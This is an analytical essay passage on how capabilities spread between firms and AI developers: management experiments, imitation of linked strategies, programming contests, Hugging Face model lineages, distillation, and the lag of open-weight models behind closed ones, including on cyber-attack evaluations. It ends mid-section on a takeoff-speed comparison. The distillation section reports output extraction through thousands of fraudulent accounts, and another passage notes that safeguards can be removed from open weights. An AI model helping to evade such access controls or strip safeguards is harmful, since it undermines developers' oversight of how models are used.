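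If good methods spread freely, differences this large should not last. Standard measurements don't fully account for better workers, newer machines or customers who will pay more, so part of the difference comes from these rather than from methods. Individual gaps also shrink over time. Syverson reports that a factory typically keeps 60% to 80% of its productivity advantage or disadvantage from one year to the next. At 70%, about half of a gap would remain after two years and a sixth after five. The industry stays uneven because new gaps open as old ones close.

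A field experiment in India tested whether firms were missing methods that would have benefited them. For *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) worked with large textile firms near Mumbai. They randomly chose 14 plants to receive five months of free help from an international consulting company, and gave six others only a month of diagnosis for comparison. The consultants introduced 38 standard practices, such as recording quality defects, scheduling machine maintenance and tracking yarn stocks. Many of these had been ordinary in factories elsewhere for decades.

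The practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year, mainly by reducing defects, waste and excess stock. Within three years, the firms that had received help had also opened more plants. The researchers found that firms hadn't adopted the practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. Some owners had never heard of a practice, and others didn't believe it would be profitable in their own factory. Competition didn't drive badly run firms out of business, because better-run firms had trouble expanding. Their owners' families had only limited time to manage more plants.

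The experiment had only 20 plants, but it was randomized, so the gains are unlikely to come from consultants picking the most promising factories. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the firms in 2017 for a follow-up, *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020). The original plants had dropped about half the practices they had adopted but were still clearly ahead of the comparison plants. Many practices had spread to other plants of the same firm, but few had spread from one firm in the study to another, even after years near a more productive neighbour.

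### Strategies made of linked choices

The Indian owners lacked information or didn't believe it. Jan Rivkin, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued that copying can fail even when a rival knows about a successful firm, believes in its approach and tries to adopt it. *Imitation of Complex Strategies* (Rivkin, 2000) describes a strategy as a set of choices that affect one another's value. For example, a low-cost airline's quick turnaround at the gate is worth more if the airline flies only one type of aircraft and serves no meals. A competitor that copies just one of these choices may gain nothing.

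Suppose a strategy consists of 20 choices, and an imitator has a 95% chance of getting each one right. If each choice contributes separately, the copy will be worth about 95% as much as the original. But if the choices are so closely linked that one mistake ruins the result, the imitator has to get all 20 right, and the chance of that is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With 100 linked choices, it would be 0.6%.

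Rivkin used computer simulations to study cases in between, where each choice affects the value of some of the others. One kind of imitator changes one thing at a time and keeps whatever helps. It often gets stuck with a strategy that no single change can improve, even though a very different strategy would be better. Alchian had described the same problem fifty years earlier, using the example of a short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. It can crawl to the top of its own rock but can't reach the top of the mound without first going down or jumping. The other kind of imitator tries to copy the whole strategy at once, and small mistakes do more harm when there are more links between choices. With enough links, the number of combinations also grows too quickly for a firm to calculate the best one.

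The 36% figure is for a single attempt, however, and an imitator that can test its copy may do much better. Suppose each of the 20 choices has only two options. The chance of exactly one mistake is about 38%, and the imitator can find it by reversing each choice in turn, which takes at most 20 tests. Including the perfect copies, 74% of attempts then succeed. If there are two mistakes, reversing a single choice brings no improvement, so the imitator has to try up to 190 pairs. With three mistakes, there are up to 1,140 combinations to try.

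Linked choices therefore protect a leader more when each test takes longer. An airline that needs a year to try each change could spend two decades looking for one mistake, while a programmer who can run a test in a minute could check all 190 pairs in an afternoon. Alchian noted that the imitator must also be able to tell whether a change helped. In a changing market, a firm may never find out, since it can't see how it would have done without the change.

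Rivkin's argument also helps explain why practices in India moved within firms more often than between them. A firm copying its own successful plant can send the same managers and look at everything, while a competitor has to guess at the parts it can't see. Other parts of a leading firm may therefore be best placed to copy its methods, in which case copying makes the leader larger instead of helping its rivals.

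### What happens when everyone can see everyone's work

Firms normally hide at least some of what they do, but programming contests let researchers observe imitation with almost nothing hidden and follow every step as one solution builds on another. Researchers can therefore closely observe cumulative culture, in which knowledge grows because people learn from others and add to what they have learned.

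*Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) analysed contests that the software company MathWorks ran over 14 years. Contestants wrote programs for a problem that has no quick exact solution. A computer scored each entry, and other contestants could then read the code, copy it and submit a changed version. The researchers compared the text of each program with that of the best program at the time, to distinguish small changes to the leading entry (tweaks) from programs that departed far from it (leaps).

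Most progress came from people who copied the current leader and changed a little. Among the entries that took the lead, these tweaks outnumbered leaps by 16 to 1. Leaps were riskier. Their scores varied much more, and most did worse than the program they were meant to beat, but a successful leap could bring a large improvement. Each entry borrowed from only a few earlier ones, but through repeated copying the leading program came to contain ideas from many people, more than any contestant had studied directly.

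Sixteen small improvements may add up to less than one leap, and all sixteen may refine an approach that a leap introduced, so counting the steps does not show where the gains came from. The pattern fits Christiano's picture of many people making steady progress, but it is also compatible with Yudkowsky's view that a new technique occasionally makes something possible. It does count against a simple version of either view, because leaps still happened despite the copying and did not leave everyone else behind. The other contestants could have the code for a successful leap on their own computers within minutes.

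The contests also lost variety as more and more entries came to resemble the leading program, because contestants preferred refining something that worked to starting again with something that probably wouldn't. Natural selection also reduces variety when one type takes over a population, but there the other types die out, whereas contestants with other ideas dropped them and adopted the leader's.

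These contests had no parallel group working in secret, so they can't show how much being able to copy helped. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, made that comparison in a two-week field experiment with 733 participants, using a real problem in computational biology. One group could see other people's solutions during the contest, while another could see them only at the end.

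Early disclosure reduced participation and effort, perhaps because contestants feared that others would take their ideas or found it easier to wait. It still led to better solutions on average, because people concentrated on the approaches that were already scoring well. Participants who worked in secret explored a wider range of approaches, but put much of their effort into ones that turned out worse.

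Copying sped up progress in this experiment, even though it weakened incentives. But each solution received a clear score, so participants knew right away what was worth copying. The contest also lasted only two weeks, and with a few more months, one of the unusual approaches might have overtaken the one everybody had converged on. And when a group needs only one excellent solution, a wide range of attempts can be more useful than a good average.

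*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) describes an experiment designed so that a loss of variety would matter. Groups of six people played a computer game in which they combined ingredients to make remedies for an imaginary disease. Good remedies could serve as ingredients for better ones. Remedies could be developed along two separate lines, and the most effective ones required combining products from both.

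In some groups, all the players could always see one another's discoveries. In others, the players worked in smaller subgroups that had only occasional contact with the rest. Discoveries spread faster in the fully connected groups, but their members soon converged on the same line of discovery and neglected the other. The partly separated groups were more likely to develop both lines and combine them when the subgroups had contact, and they ended up with more complex remedies.

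The experimenters designed the game to require two lines of discovery, so the result shows that partial separation can help, not how often it does. On a problem with only one good approach, separation would waste time. Complete isolation would not have worked either, because subgroups that never exchanged anything could not have combined their discoveries, just as Lenski's other eleven populations could not acquire the ability to live on citrate from the one that evolved it. Contact helped when it was frequent enough to pass on a discovery but rare enough to let a different one develop first.

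Ordinary secrecy may have a similar effect in industry. If a rival needs a year or more to learn how a new product works, it will spend that time developing its own approach, and some of what it builds may be worth combining with the leader's product later. Faster leaks would bring followers closer to the leader, but would also tempt them to abandon alternatives before anyone knew how good those could become. If every firm has copied the same leader, the firms can be very close to one another and still be poorly prepared for a large advance by someone using a different approach.

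## How do capabilities pass from one AI developer to another?

A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, can lose its advantage through published papers, employees who join a rival, open-weight releases, news that an approach works, distillation or theft. Rivals can learn parts of the method for building a model from papers and new employees. An open-weight release gives them the finished model, and distillation lets them copy its behaviour by training their own model on its outputs. Theft can give them the method or the model. A rival that has copied only the behaviour may match the leader on many tasks without knowing how to build the next model.

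### Papers, employees and proof that something works

AI developers can get ideas for free from one another's published papers. In 2017, researchers at Google described the transformer, a neural network design that OpenAI then used for its GPT models. Nearly all large language models still use it. But developers who learn an idea this way have to write their own code, gather their own training data and pay for their own computers. Researchers also leave things out of their papers, including most of their failed attempts, and a company can decide not to publish at all.

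How much a follower misses by relying on published papers depends on what drives progress. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, suggests that most gains in training efficiency may come from better data rather than new algorithms. If so, papers transfer the less valuable part, because a few pages can describe an algorithm well enough for a good engineer to reproduce it but can't contain the data.

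Employees know much of what papers omit, such as which settings fail in a large training run or which promising idea didn't work after six months of effort. Nelson and Winter would call a lot of this tacit knowledge. A rival can get it by hiring them, and California, where many AI companies are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that would stop people from joining a competitor. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals, in 2021.

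But employees can't lawfully take the code, the data or the model with them, and each knows only part of the work. If a training method consists of many linked choices, like the strategies in Rivkin's simulations, someone who knows a fifth of the choices may bring the new employer very little, though a team that leaves together can bring much more.

The easiest thing to copy is the knowledge that something is possible. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, mentions this "proof-of-concept effect" as one reason followers may progress quickly. Suppose an approach costs $100 million to try, has a 10% chance of working, and would earn $500 million if it did. A developer that tries it loses $50 million on average. If a rival shows that the approach works, and the chance of success rises to 60%, trying it makes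 an average profit of $200 million. The follower still has to work out how to do it, and may not even know which approach the rival took if the rival announces only a result.

### Copying the finished model

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with suitable computers can then copy the model exactly, run it and modify it. However, the developer often keeps the training data and code private, in which case recipients couldn't rebuild the model from scratch.

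Publication is also irreversible. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, a developer that has released the weights can't withdraw them, monitor how people use them or stop users from removing the safeguards. (AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute.)

Someone can also copy a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, by stealing those weights. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The thief has to get past the developer's security and then pay for the computers to run the model. The copy starts to go out of date immediately because it doesn't include the developer's later improvements. Stolen code and internal documents could be worth more in the long run, since they may reveal the training method.

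### Family trees on Hugging Face

People who download open weights often publish their own modified versions, so researchers can follow copying with modification directly. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Each record lists details such as the model's licence, languages and task. Someone who fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new data) can also name the original in the new model's record. The researchers reconstructed family trees by following these links from child to parent.

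In one family tree, a model from IBM's Granite series has 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, five were fine-tuned and 13 were quantizations, which store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had children of their own. Some family trees on the site are nearly 40 generations deep. The ten largest families grew along S-shaped curves, as the number of firms using a new machine did in Mansfield's industries.

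The researchers measured resemblance by comparing the terms in two models' records, giving rare terms more weight. Models from the same family resembled each other much more than random pairs did. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent.

Random mutation would make siblings resemble each other less than they resemble their parent. Suppose a parent has 100 traits and each child changes ten at random. Each child shares 90 traits with the parent, but the two children share only about 81 with each other, because they have mostly changed different ones. If both children instead change the same ten traits in the same way, each shares 90 with the parent and all 100 with its sibling. The higher resemblance between siblings therefore suggests that people tend to change models in similar ways.

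| Trait | How it changes from parent to child |
|---|---|
| Licence | About 15% of children have a different one, and 84% of these changes fit a single order, broadly from restrictive to permissive licences |
| Languages | Parents often support many, while children list one or a few, usually including English |
| Documentation | A child's description is about half as long, and about 30% of derived models have text that mentions automatic generation |
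| Task | About 23% of children have a different one, and 95% of these changes fit a single order, from basic processing of text and speech towards more specialised uses |

Some of the licence changes may break the original terms. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the same agreement. Yet when developers change the licence on models descended from Gemma, they most often choose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such condition. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. A restrictive licence may therefore do little to stop copying once the weights are public.

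This consistent drift belongs to the second term of the Price equation, which covers systematic differences between parents and offspring. Open models on Hugging Face inherit traits from parent models, as organisms do, but people choose the direction of the changes, as they do in industry.

However, the records contain little information about what the models can do, so the study doesn't show whether capabilities improve from one generation to the next. Fine-tuning software also writes standard text into many records, which could make sibling models look more alike than they are. The trees contain only relationships that somebody recorded. For example, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 model appear as unrelated because Alibaba released each as a separate original. The trees would also miss a copy whose maker hid where it came from.

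Developers can also merge two models into one, which Laufer and colleagues compare to sexual reproduction. Merging could combine improvements from separate lineages, which is hard for bacteria that reproduce asexually. Merging is still much rarer than fine-tuning, and the comparison of parents and siblings leaves it out.

### How distillation works

A developer that can't get a model's weights can still use its outputs to copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate method that frontier developers routinely apply to their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

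The student's developer collects prompts that cover the skills it wants, such as programming problems. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, perhaps discarding any that fail a check. It then trains the student to give those answers to the same prompts. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training raises the student's probability for the token that the teacher chose.

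The student learns more from each answer if its developer can also see the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives 90% to Canberra, 7% to Sydney and 3% to everything else. The student gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. Training reduces a measure of the mismatch called cross-entropy:

loss = −(*p*₁ ln *q*₁ + *p*₂ ln *q*₂ + *p*₃ ln *q*₃)

Here the *p*s are the teacher's probabilities and the *q*s are the student's. The loss starts at 0.61 and reaches its minimum, 0.39, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

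A developer that asks another company's model for the capital of Australia and gets only text back sees a single answer, usually Canberra. It would have to repeat the question about 300 times to tell with reasonable confidence that Sydney's probability is 7% rather than 4%. A company distilling its own model can see all the probabilities, and so can anyone distilling an open-weight model. Outsiders who use a closed model usually have to work mainly from text.

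Distillation passes on behaviour without the training method because the student learns only how the teacher responds to the prompts. Many training methods could have produced the same answers, so the answers don't reveal which data the teacher's developer used, how it rewarded good work or what it tried first. The student may also do worse on tasks that the prompts didn't cover. To surpass the teacher, the student's developer needs another source of improvement, such as further training of its own.

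This limit matters less if Epoch AI is right about data. A strong model's answers to well-chosen questions are high-quality training data, which papers don't transfer. Distillation may then give a follower the most valuable part of the leader's work, even though the follower can't see how the leader did it.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, violating its terms of service and regional restrictions. A busy programmer might reach the average of about 670 exchanges per account in a few months, so individual accounts might not have looked unusual.

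AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, less than 1% of the total. DeepSeek's exchanges reportedly focused on reasoning, and the other two companies' on programming and the use of software tools. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek would have collected 300 million tokens and MiniMax 26 billion. Leading models train on trillions of tokens, so both companies could only have used the answers to supplement other data, though a small set of good examples can still teach a model a particular skill.

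These counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. They measure how much the accounts used Claude, not how much better the resulting models became. To find that out, someone would have to train the same model with and without Claude's answers and compare the two.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Tests of released models can measure how long followers take to catch up, whichever route they use. Open-weight models are convenient followers to study because anyone can test them and the most capable models in recent years have been closed.

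To compare models over several years, researchers need more than one benchmark, or standard set of test questions, since each soon becomes too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability:

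expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *a*, which sets how steeply scores rise with capability, is 2, a model one unit better should score 88%. Researchers fit these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which lets them compare models that never took the same test. A single number can't represent every skill, though. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted at programming and worse on a test involving images.

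Epoch AI uses a rescaled version of this method, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The lag for each day is the number of days since the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that open-weight model.

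Three models from their data illustrate the calculation. GPT-5, from August 2025, has an index score of 150.0. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025, has 153.5, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, has 151.6. If these were the only models, then by 1 May 2026 open-weight developers would have caught up with the frontier as it stood on 17 November 2025, the day before Gemini 3 Pro came out. The lag would be about five and a half months. Counting from the release of GPT-5, the model that Kimi K2.6 had overtaken, would give a lag of almost nine months.

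The scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. Under this lenient rule, the average lag is four months. The lag rises to six months if the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's.

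The capability gap, meaning the difference in measured capability between leader and follower at a given time, averaged 8 index points (90% interval 7 to 11). That is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The headline figure of four months may therefore make the gap seem smaller than it is.

Epoch's earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. The increase since then is smaller than the difference between the two rules for 2026, so it is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. The lag also varies widely between cases. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that it took more than a year for an open model, Meta's Llama-3-405B, to match GPT-4 on the programming benchmark WeirdML. The first strong open model trained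 for step-by-step reasoning came only four months after OpenAI's.

Public benchmarks probably make open models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on public benchmarks and private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI suggests that open-weight developers may put more effort into raising public scores. Some of the difference could also come from poor hosting, which can make a model perform worse. People who run private benchmarks often use outside companies to host open Chinese models so that the questions stay secret. The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.

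None of these comparisons include unreleased models, so if a leading developer keeps its best model for internal use, the true lag is longer than the measured one. How often this happens matters most when judging whether one developer can pull far ahead.

An open model with a short lag can still score well below the current leader. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on another combined index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60.

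### The lag on cyber tasks

In July 2026, AISI reported that open models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months in one area, attacks on computer systems, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It based the newer estimate on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI finds a closed model with similar results to the open one and counts the months between their release dates. Epoch AI counts from the day the frontier moved beyond the open model's level, so the two organisations' figures are not directly comparable.

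AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed comparably to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

A longer test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had not been among the best models at such tasks, so DeepSeek's lag on this test was longer than the headline range. AISI gives the network simulations less weight because it has only a few of them, and it thinks the open models might have done slightly better with more effort to get the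 best out of them.

Nobody can measure a lag until a follower has caught up. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps, so its four-month lag doesn't show how long open developers will need to match the April models. Measured lags leave out the leads that still stand, some of which may turn out to be the longest.

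AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model beat GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks but remained far behind the leading American models. The article raises distillation as a possible explanation for the gap. That would make sense if closed models refuse most requests for help with attacks, because a model trained on their answers would then have few examples of such help to learn from.

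### How much less computing does a follower need?

Followers can offer similar abilities at a lower price. A 100-million-token run of AISI's network simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Followers can also spend less on training. Researchers measure this saving by the rate of decline in the computing needed to reach a fixed level of capability.

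MIRI estimates that the computing needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. Ho and colleagues' main estimate is a factor of 6, with a range from 1 (no fall) to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three other estimates between about 3 and 4. At a factor of 6 a year, a follower four months behind needs 55% of the leader's computing, and one a year behind needs 17%. At a factor of 60, the same followers need 26% and less than 2%.

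MIRI picks a combined benchmark score, such as 30 points, and finds the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. It fits a line through these models to estimate how fast the compute needed for that score falls, and repeats this for scores of 5, 10, 15 and so on. The median rate is a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average is a factor of about 60.

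A few unusual models can distort these lines. For 45 points, the rate is about 30,000 a year, based on six models released within seven months. The first was xAI's Grok 3, which took an enormous amount of computing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with roughly a tenth as much, but training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. The method also uses the lowest figure at each stage, so an underestimate of a model's computing is likely to end up in the trend.

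In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B were responsible for the result. The author removed both and got factors of 16 and 44, and the critic agreed that the objection was wrong. The author also compared two Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one was more capable despite using about a tenth of the computing, which is a factor of roughly 40 a year.

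Ho and colleagues took a less direct route. They assumed that capability depends on training computing *F* and on the quality of the methods and data, *b*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

The estimate of *k* comes from families of models that Meta trained in the same way but at different sizes. On average, multiplying the computing by *e* (about 2.72) added 0.168 units of capability. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 units a year. To match a year of that improvement through computing alone, a developer would have to multiply its computing by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

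This calculation is very sensitive to *k*, which is estimated from only three families of four models each. A small *k* leads to a large factor because, if extra computing adds little capability, much more of it is needed to match a given improvement in methods. The Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4 a year, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. The same researchers also tried a direct method much like MIRI's and got a median of about 10, with results from 2 to 400.

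The estimates also measure different things. Ho and colleagues' main estimate leaves out distilled models, because the computing that went into the teacher doesn't appear in the student's total. This is reasonable for measuring how fast methods are improving at the frontier. MIRI includes distilled models because it wants to know how much computing a follower needs when it can learn from existing models. MIRI's estimate is therefore the relevant one for a comparison with firms copying one another, but its higher factor doesn't measure how fast the leader improves.

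Even as a measure of catching up, MIRI's figure is probably somewhat high. Newer developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks, or test questions may have leaked into the training data. Newer models also often reason at length before answering, which saves computing in training but takes more each time somebody uses the model. The author's overall estimate is a factor of 20, with an 80% chance that the figure lies between 2 and 200.

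The author and the critic made similar forecasts of how much training compute a developer would need by the end of September 2026 to roughly match a DeepSeek model from a year earlier. The author forecast a twentieth of the original amount, and the critic forecast about a thirteenth. The critic warned that this kind of forecast overstates real progress in catching up, for the reasons above.

Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5, which came out almost six months earlier. That difference is well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about eleven times as much computing to train, though it labels that figure speculative. But OpenAI can also use better methods, and it has a much larger budget to apply them with. So the fact that Moonshot matched a 2025 model with less computing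 doesn't mean it can afford to build the leading model of 2026.

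## What timescale does each analogy imply?

In their 2021 exchange, Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that a delay of tens of millions of years was reasonable in evolution but would be long in industry. Neither compared it with an actual delay in AI. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models in early 2026. If "tens of millions" means 30 million, the delay in evolution was about 90 million times as long. Ordinary industry is much closer to AI, since the 3.4 years that Agarwal and Gort found between a new product and the arrival of competitors is about ten times the AI figure.

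We can allow for the much faster overall pace of AI progress by dividing each lag by the length of the process it belongs to.

### Lag as a share of the whole process

Animals have existed for roughly 600 million years, and evolution's 30-million-year delay is 5% of that. Many people date modern deep learning from 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. AI's four-month delay is 2.4% of the 14 years since then. As a share of each history, the delay in evolution is only about twice as long as the one in AI, compared with 90 million times as long in absolute terms.

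This result depends heavily on the starting dates, which are approximate for evolution and open to argument for AI.

| Process | Approximate length | Lag | Lag as a share of the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| All life | 4 billion years | 30 million years | 0.8% |
| Animals | 600 million years | 30 million years | 5% |
| Primates | 65 million years | 30 million years | 46% |
| AI as a research field, since 1956 | 70 years | 4 months | 0.5% |
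| Deep learning, since 2012 | 14 years | 4 months | 2.4% |
| Transformers, since 2017 | 9 years | 4 months | 4% |
| Reasoning models, since September 2024 | 2 years | 4 months | 17% |

The evolutionary lag can look nearly 100 times as long as the AI lag if one compares primates with the whole of AI research, or about a twentieth as long if one compares all life with reasoning models.

Christiano's lag is the time other species would need to catch up with humans, whereas Epoch AI measures how long ago the frontier was at the follower's level. Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor about six or seven million years ago. If that ancestor was about as clever as a modern chimpanzee, chimpanzees are at most seven million years behind by Epoch's method, or about 1% of animal evolution. Christiano's lag is several times longer. The two methods agree only if the follower repeats the leader's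 progress at the leader's original speed.

Counting generations gives a very different answer. At 25 years per generation, 30 million years is 1.2 million generations. In Epoch AI's data, 13 reasoning models set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, or about one every 53 days. A four-month lag is therefore little more than two record-setting releases. This makes AI developers look far closer together than species, as Christiano would expect. However, the two kinds of generation are hardly comparable, because engineers can change as much as they like between models, while apes differ only slightly from their parents.

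If the shares in the table really are similar, the fact that AI companies catch up in months is no reason to expect a close race, because the leader may get as far in those months as evolution did in millions of years. The similar shares are no reason to expect a runaway leader either, because being behind by some share of the time doesn't mean being behind by the same share of the progress. If animals had become more capable at a steady rate, a species 5% behind in time would have 95% of the leader's abilities, and humans would not stand out much. In fact, farming, writing and industry all appeared within roughly the last 10,000 years, or 0.002% of animal evolution.

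The more useful comparison is therefore between the lag and the period in which the leader makes its decisive gains. Yudkowsky thought that an investor choosing among species would have seen nothing exciting about humans until about 10,000 years ago. A lag of 30 million years is 3,000 times as long as the period since then, so other species had no time to respond. In AI, the corresponding period is takeoff. A follower four months behind would begin a four-year takeoff when the leader was a twelfth of the way through, but would begin a two-week takeoff months after the leader had finished.

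Whether four months is a long delay depends on how long takeoff will last, which is what the two men disagreed about.

### Do things that people copy change faster than animals?

Researchers have tried to measure cultural and biological change on a single scale. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared 573 rates of change in human artefacts with 503 rates of change in animals. The artefacts included arrowheads, pots, clay pipes and houses, and he used only simple dimensions, such as length or thickness. He measured change in darwins:

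rate = ln(*x*₂ / *x*₁) / Δ*t*

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the average size at the start and end, and Δ*t* is the time between them in millions of years. If the walls of a village's pots thicken from 10 mm to 10.2 mm in one year, the rate is about 19,800 darwins. If the thickness then stays the same, comparing the first pots with those made a thousand years later gives a rate of about 20 darwins.

The same change can therefore look fast or slow depending on the interval between measurements. Sizes often go up and down, or stop changing once they suit their purpose, so rates over long intervals tend to be low. Fossils are often much further apart in time than artefacts, so simply comparing their average rates is misleading. To correct for this, Perreault fitted one line for animals and another for artefacts, each showing how the rate falls as the interval grows, and compared the two lines at the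 same interval.

Over one year, the typical animal trait changed by about 1.5% and the typical artefact by 2.2%, so artefacts changed about 1.5 times as fast in darwins, which measure proportional change on a logarithmic scale. Over 1,000 years, the changes were 6% and 42%, and artefacts changed 5.7 times as fast. The estimated rates are equal over an interval of between one and two months, and the gap widens over longer intervals. However, Perreault notes that some quick changes in animals may not be evolution, since an animal's body can respond to its surroundings without genetic change.

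Perreault's figures may understate how fast culture changes. When one style of pot suddenly replaces another, archaeologists often can't tell whether the potters changed their methods or new people moved in. Perreault used only cases with evidence of continuity, so he probably missed some of the fastest changes.

Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite result in 2020. They studied 17,094 American hit songs, 2,210 car models, 2,203 nineteenth-century novels and 170,577 articles from the British Medical Journal, according to Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*. Each collection covered about 50 or 60 years, and in each the researchers tracked many traits, such as loud guitars in songs, engine power in cars and the subjects of medical articles. They found that these traits changed at about the same rate as those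 of wild animals such as Darwin's finches and the scarlet tiger moth.

Lambert and his colleagues measured change in haldanes, the number of standard deviations by which an average moves per generation. A standard deviation measures how much individuals typically differ from the average. Suppose the average length of a car and the average width of a beak both increase by 1% in a year. The two rates are identical in darwins. But if the standard deviation is 10% of the average for cars and 2% for beaks, and a generation lasts one year for both, cars change at 0.1 haldanes and beaks at 0.5. Perreault avoided haldanes because archaeologists often don't report how much artefacts vary, and because nobody knows how long a generation lasts for objects such as pots.

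The two studies also used different animals. Perreault's sample was broad and included many fossils, while Lambert's team chose populations that biologists had studied hoping to watch evolution happen. Scientific American reports that the team regarded these populations as close to the upper limit for the speed of evolution in the wild. On Perreault's lines, artefacts change only about three times as fast as animals in general over an interval of 50 years, so it isn't surprising that some of the fastest-evolving animals keep up with culture.

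Perreault objected that these animals have generations of about a year. In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), he argued that the relevant comparison is with a species that lives as long as we do. If a moth population and a human population both evolve at 0.1 haldanes, they change equally fast per generation, but with 20-year human generations, the moths change 20 times as fast per year. A song style that changes as fast as moths do is therefore changing far faster than human bodies could. Leroi agreed that even the slowest cultural objects in his study change faster than human biology, but he thought a year was a reasonable generation for pop songs because musicians take roughly that long to write and release new music influenced by existing songs.

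So the studies agree more than they seem to. Both are compatible with culture changing faster than humans evolve, and neither suggests that it changes anything like 90 million times faster. That factor comes from comparing how long followers need to catch up in one very difficult ability, while Perreault measured the sizes of objects. Thicker pot walls or louder guitars aren't necessarily improvements. Fashions also reverse, which cancels out much of the change over 50 years, whereas AI developers are all trying to increase capability. Neither study included computers, which Leroi expected to change very fast compared with living things.

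### How large a gap does a lag leave?

If progress is steady, a follower's lag and the capability gap are related by:

gap = rate of progress × lag

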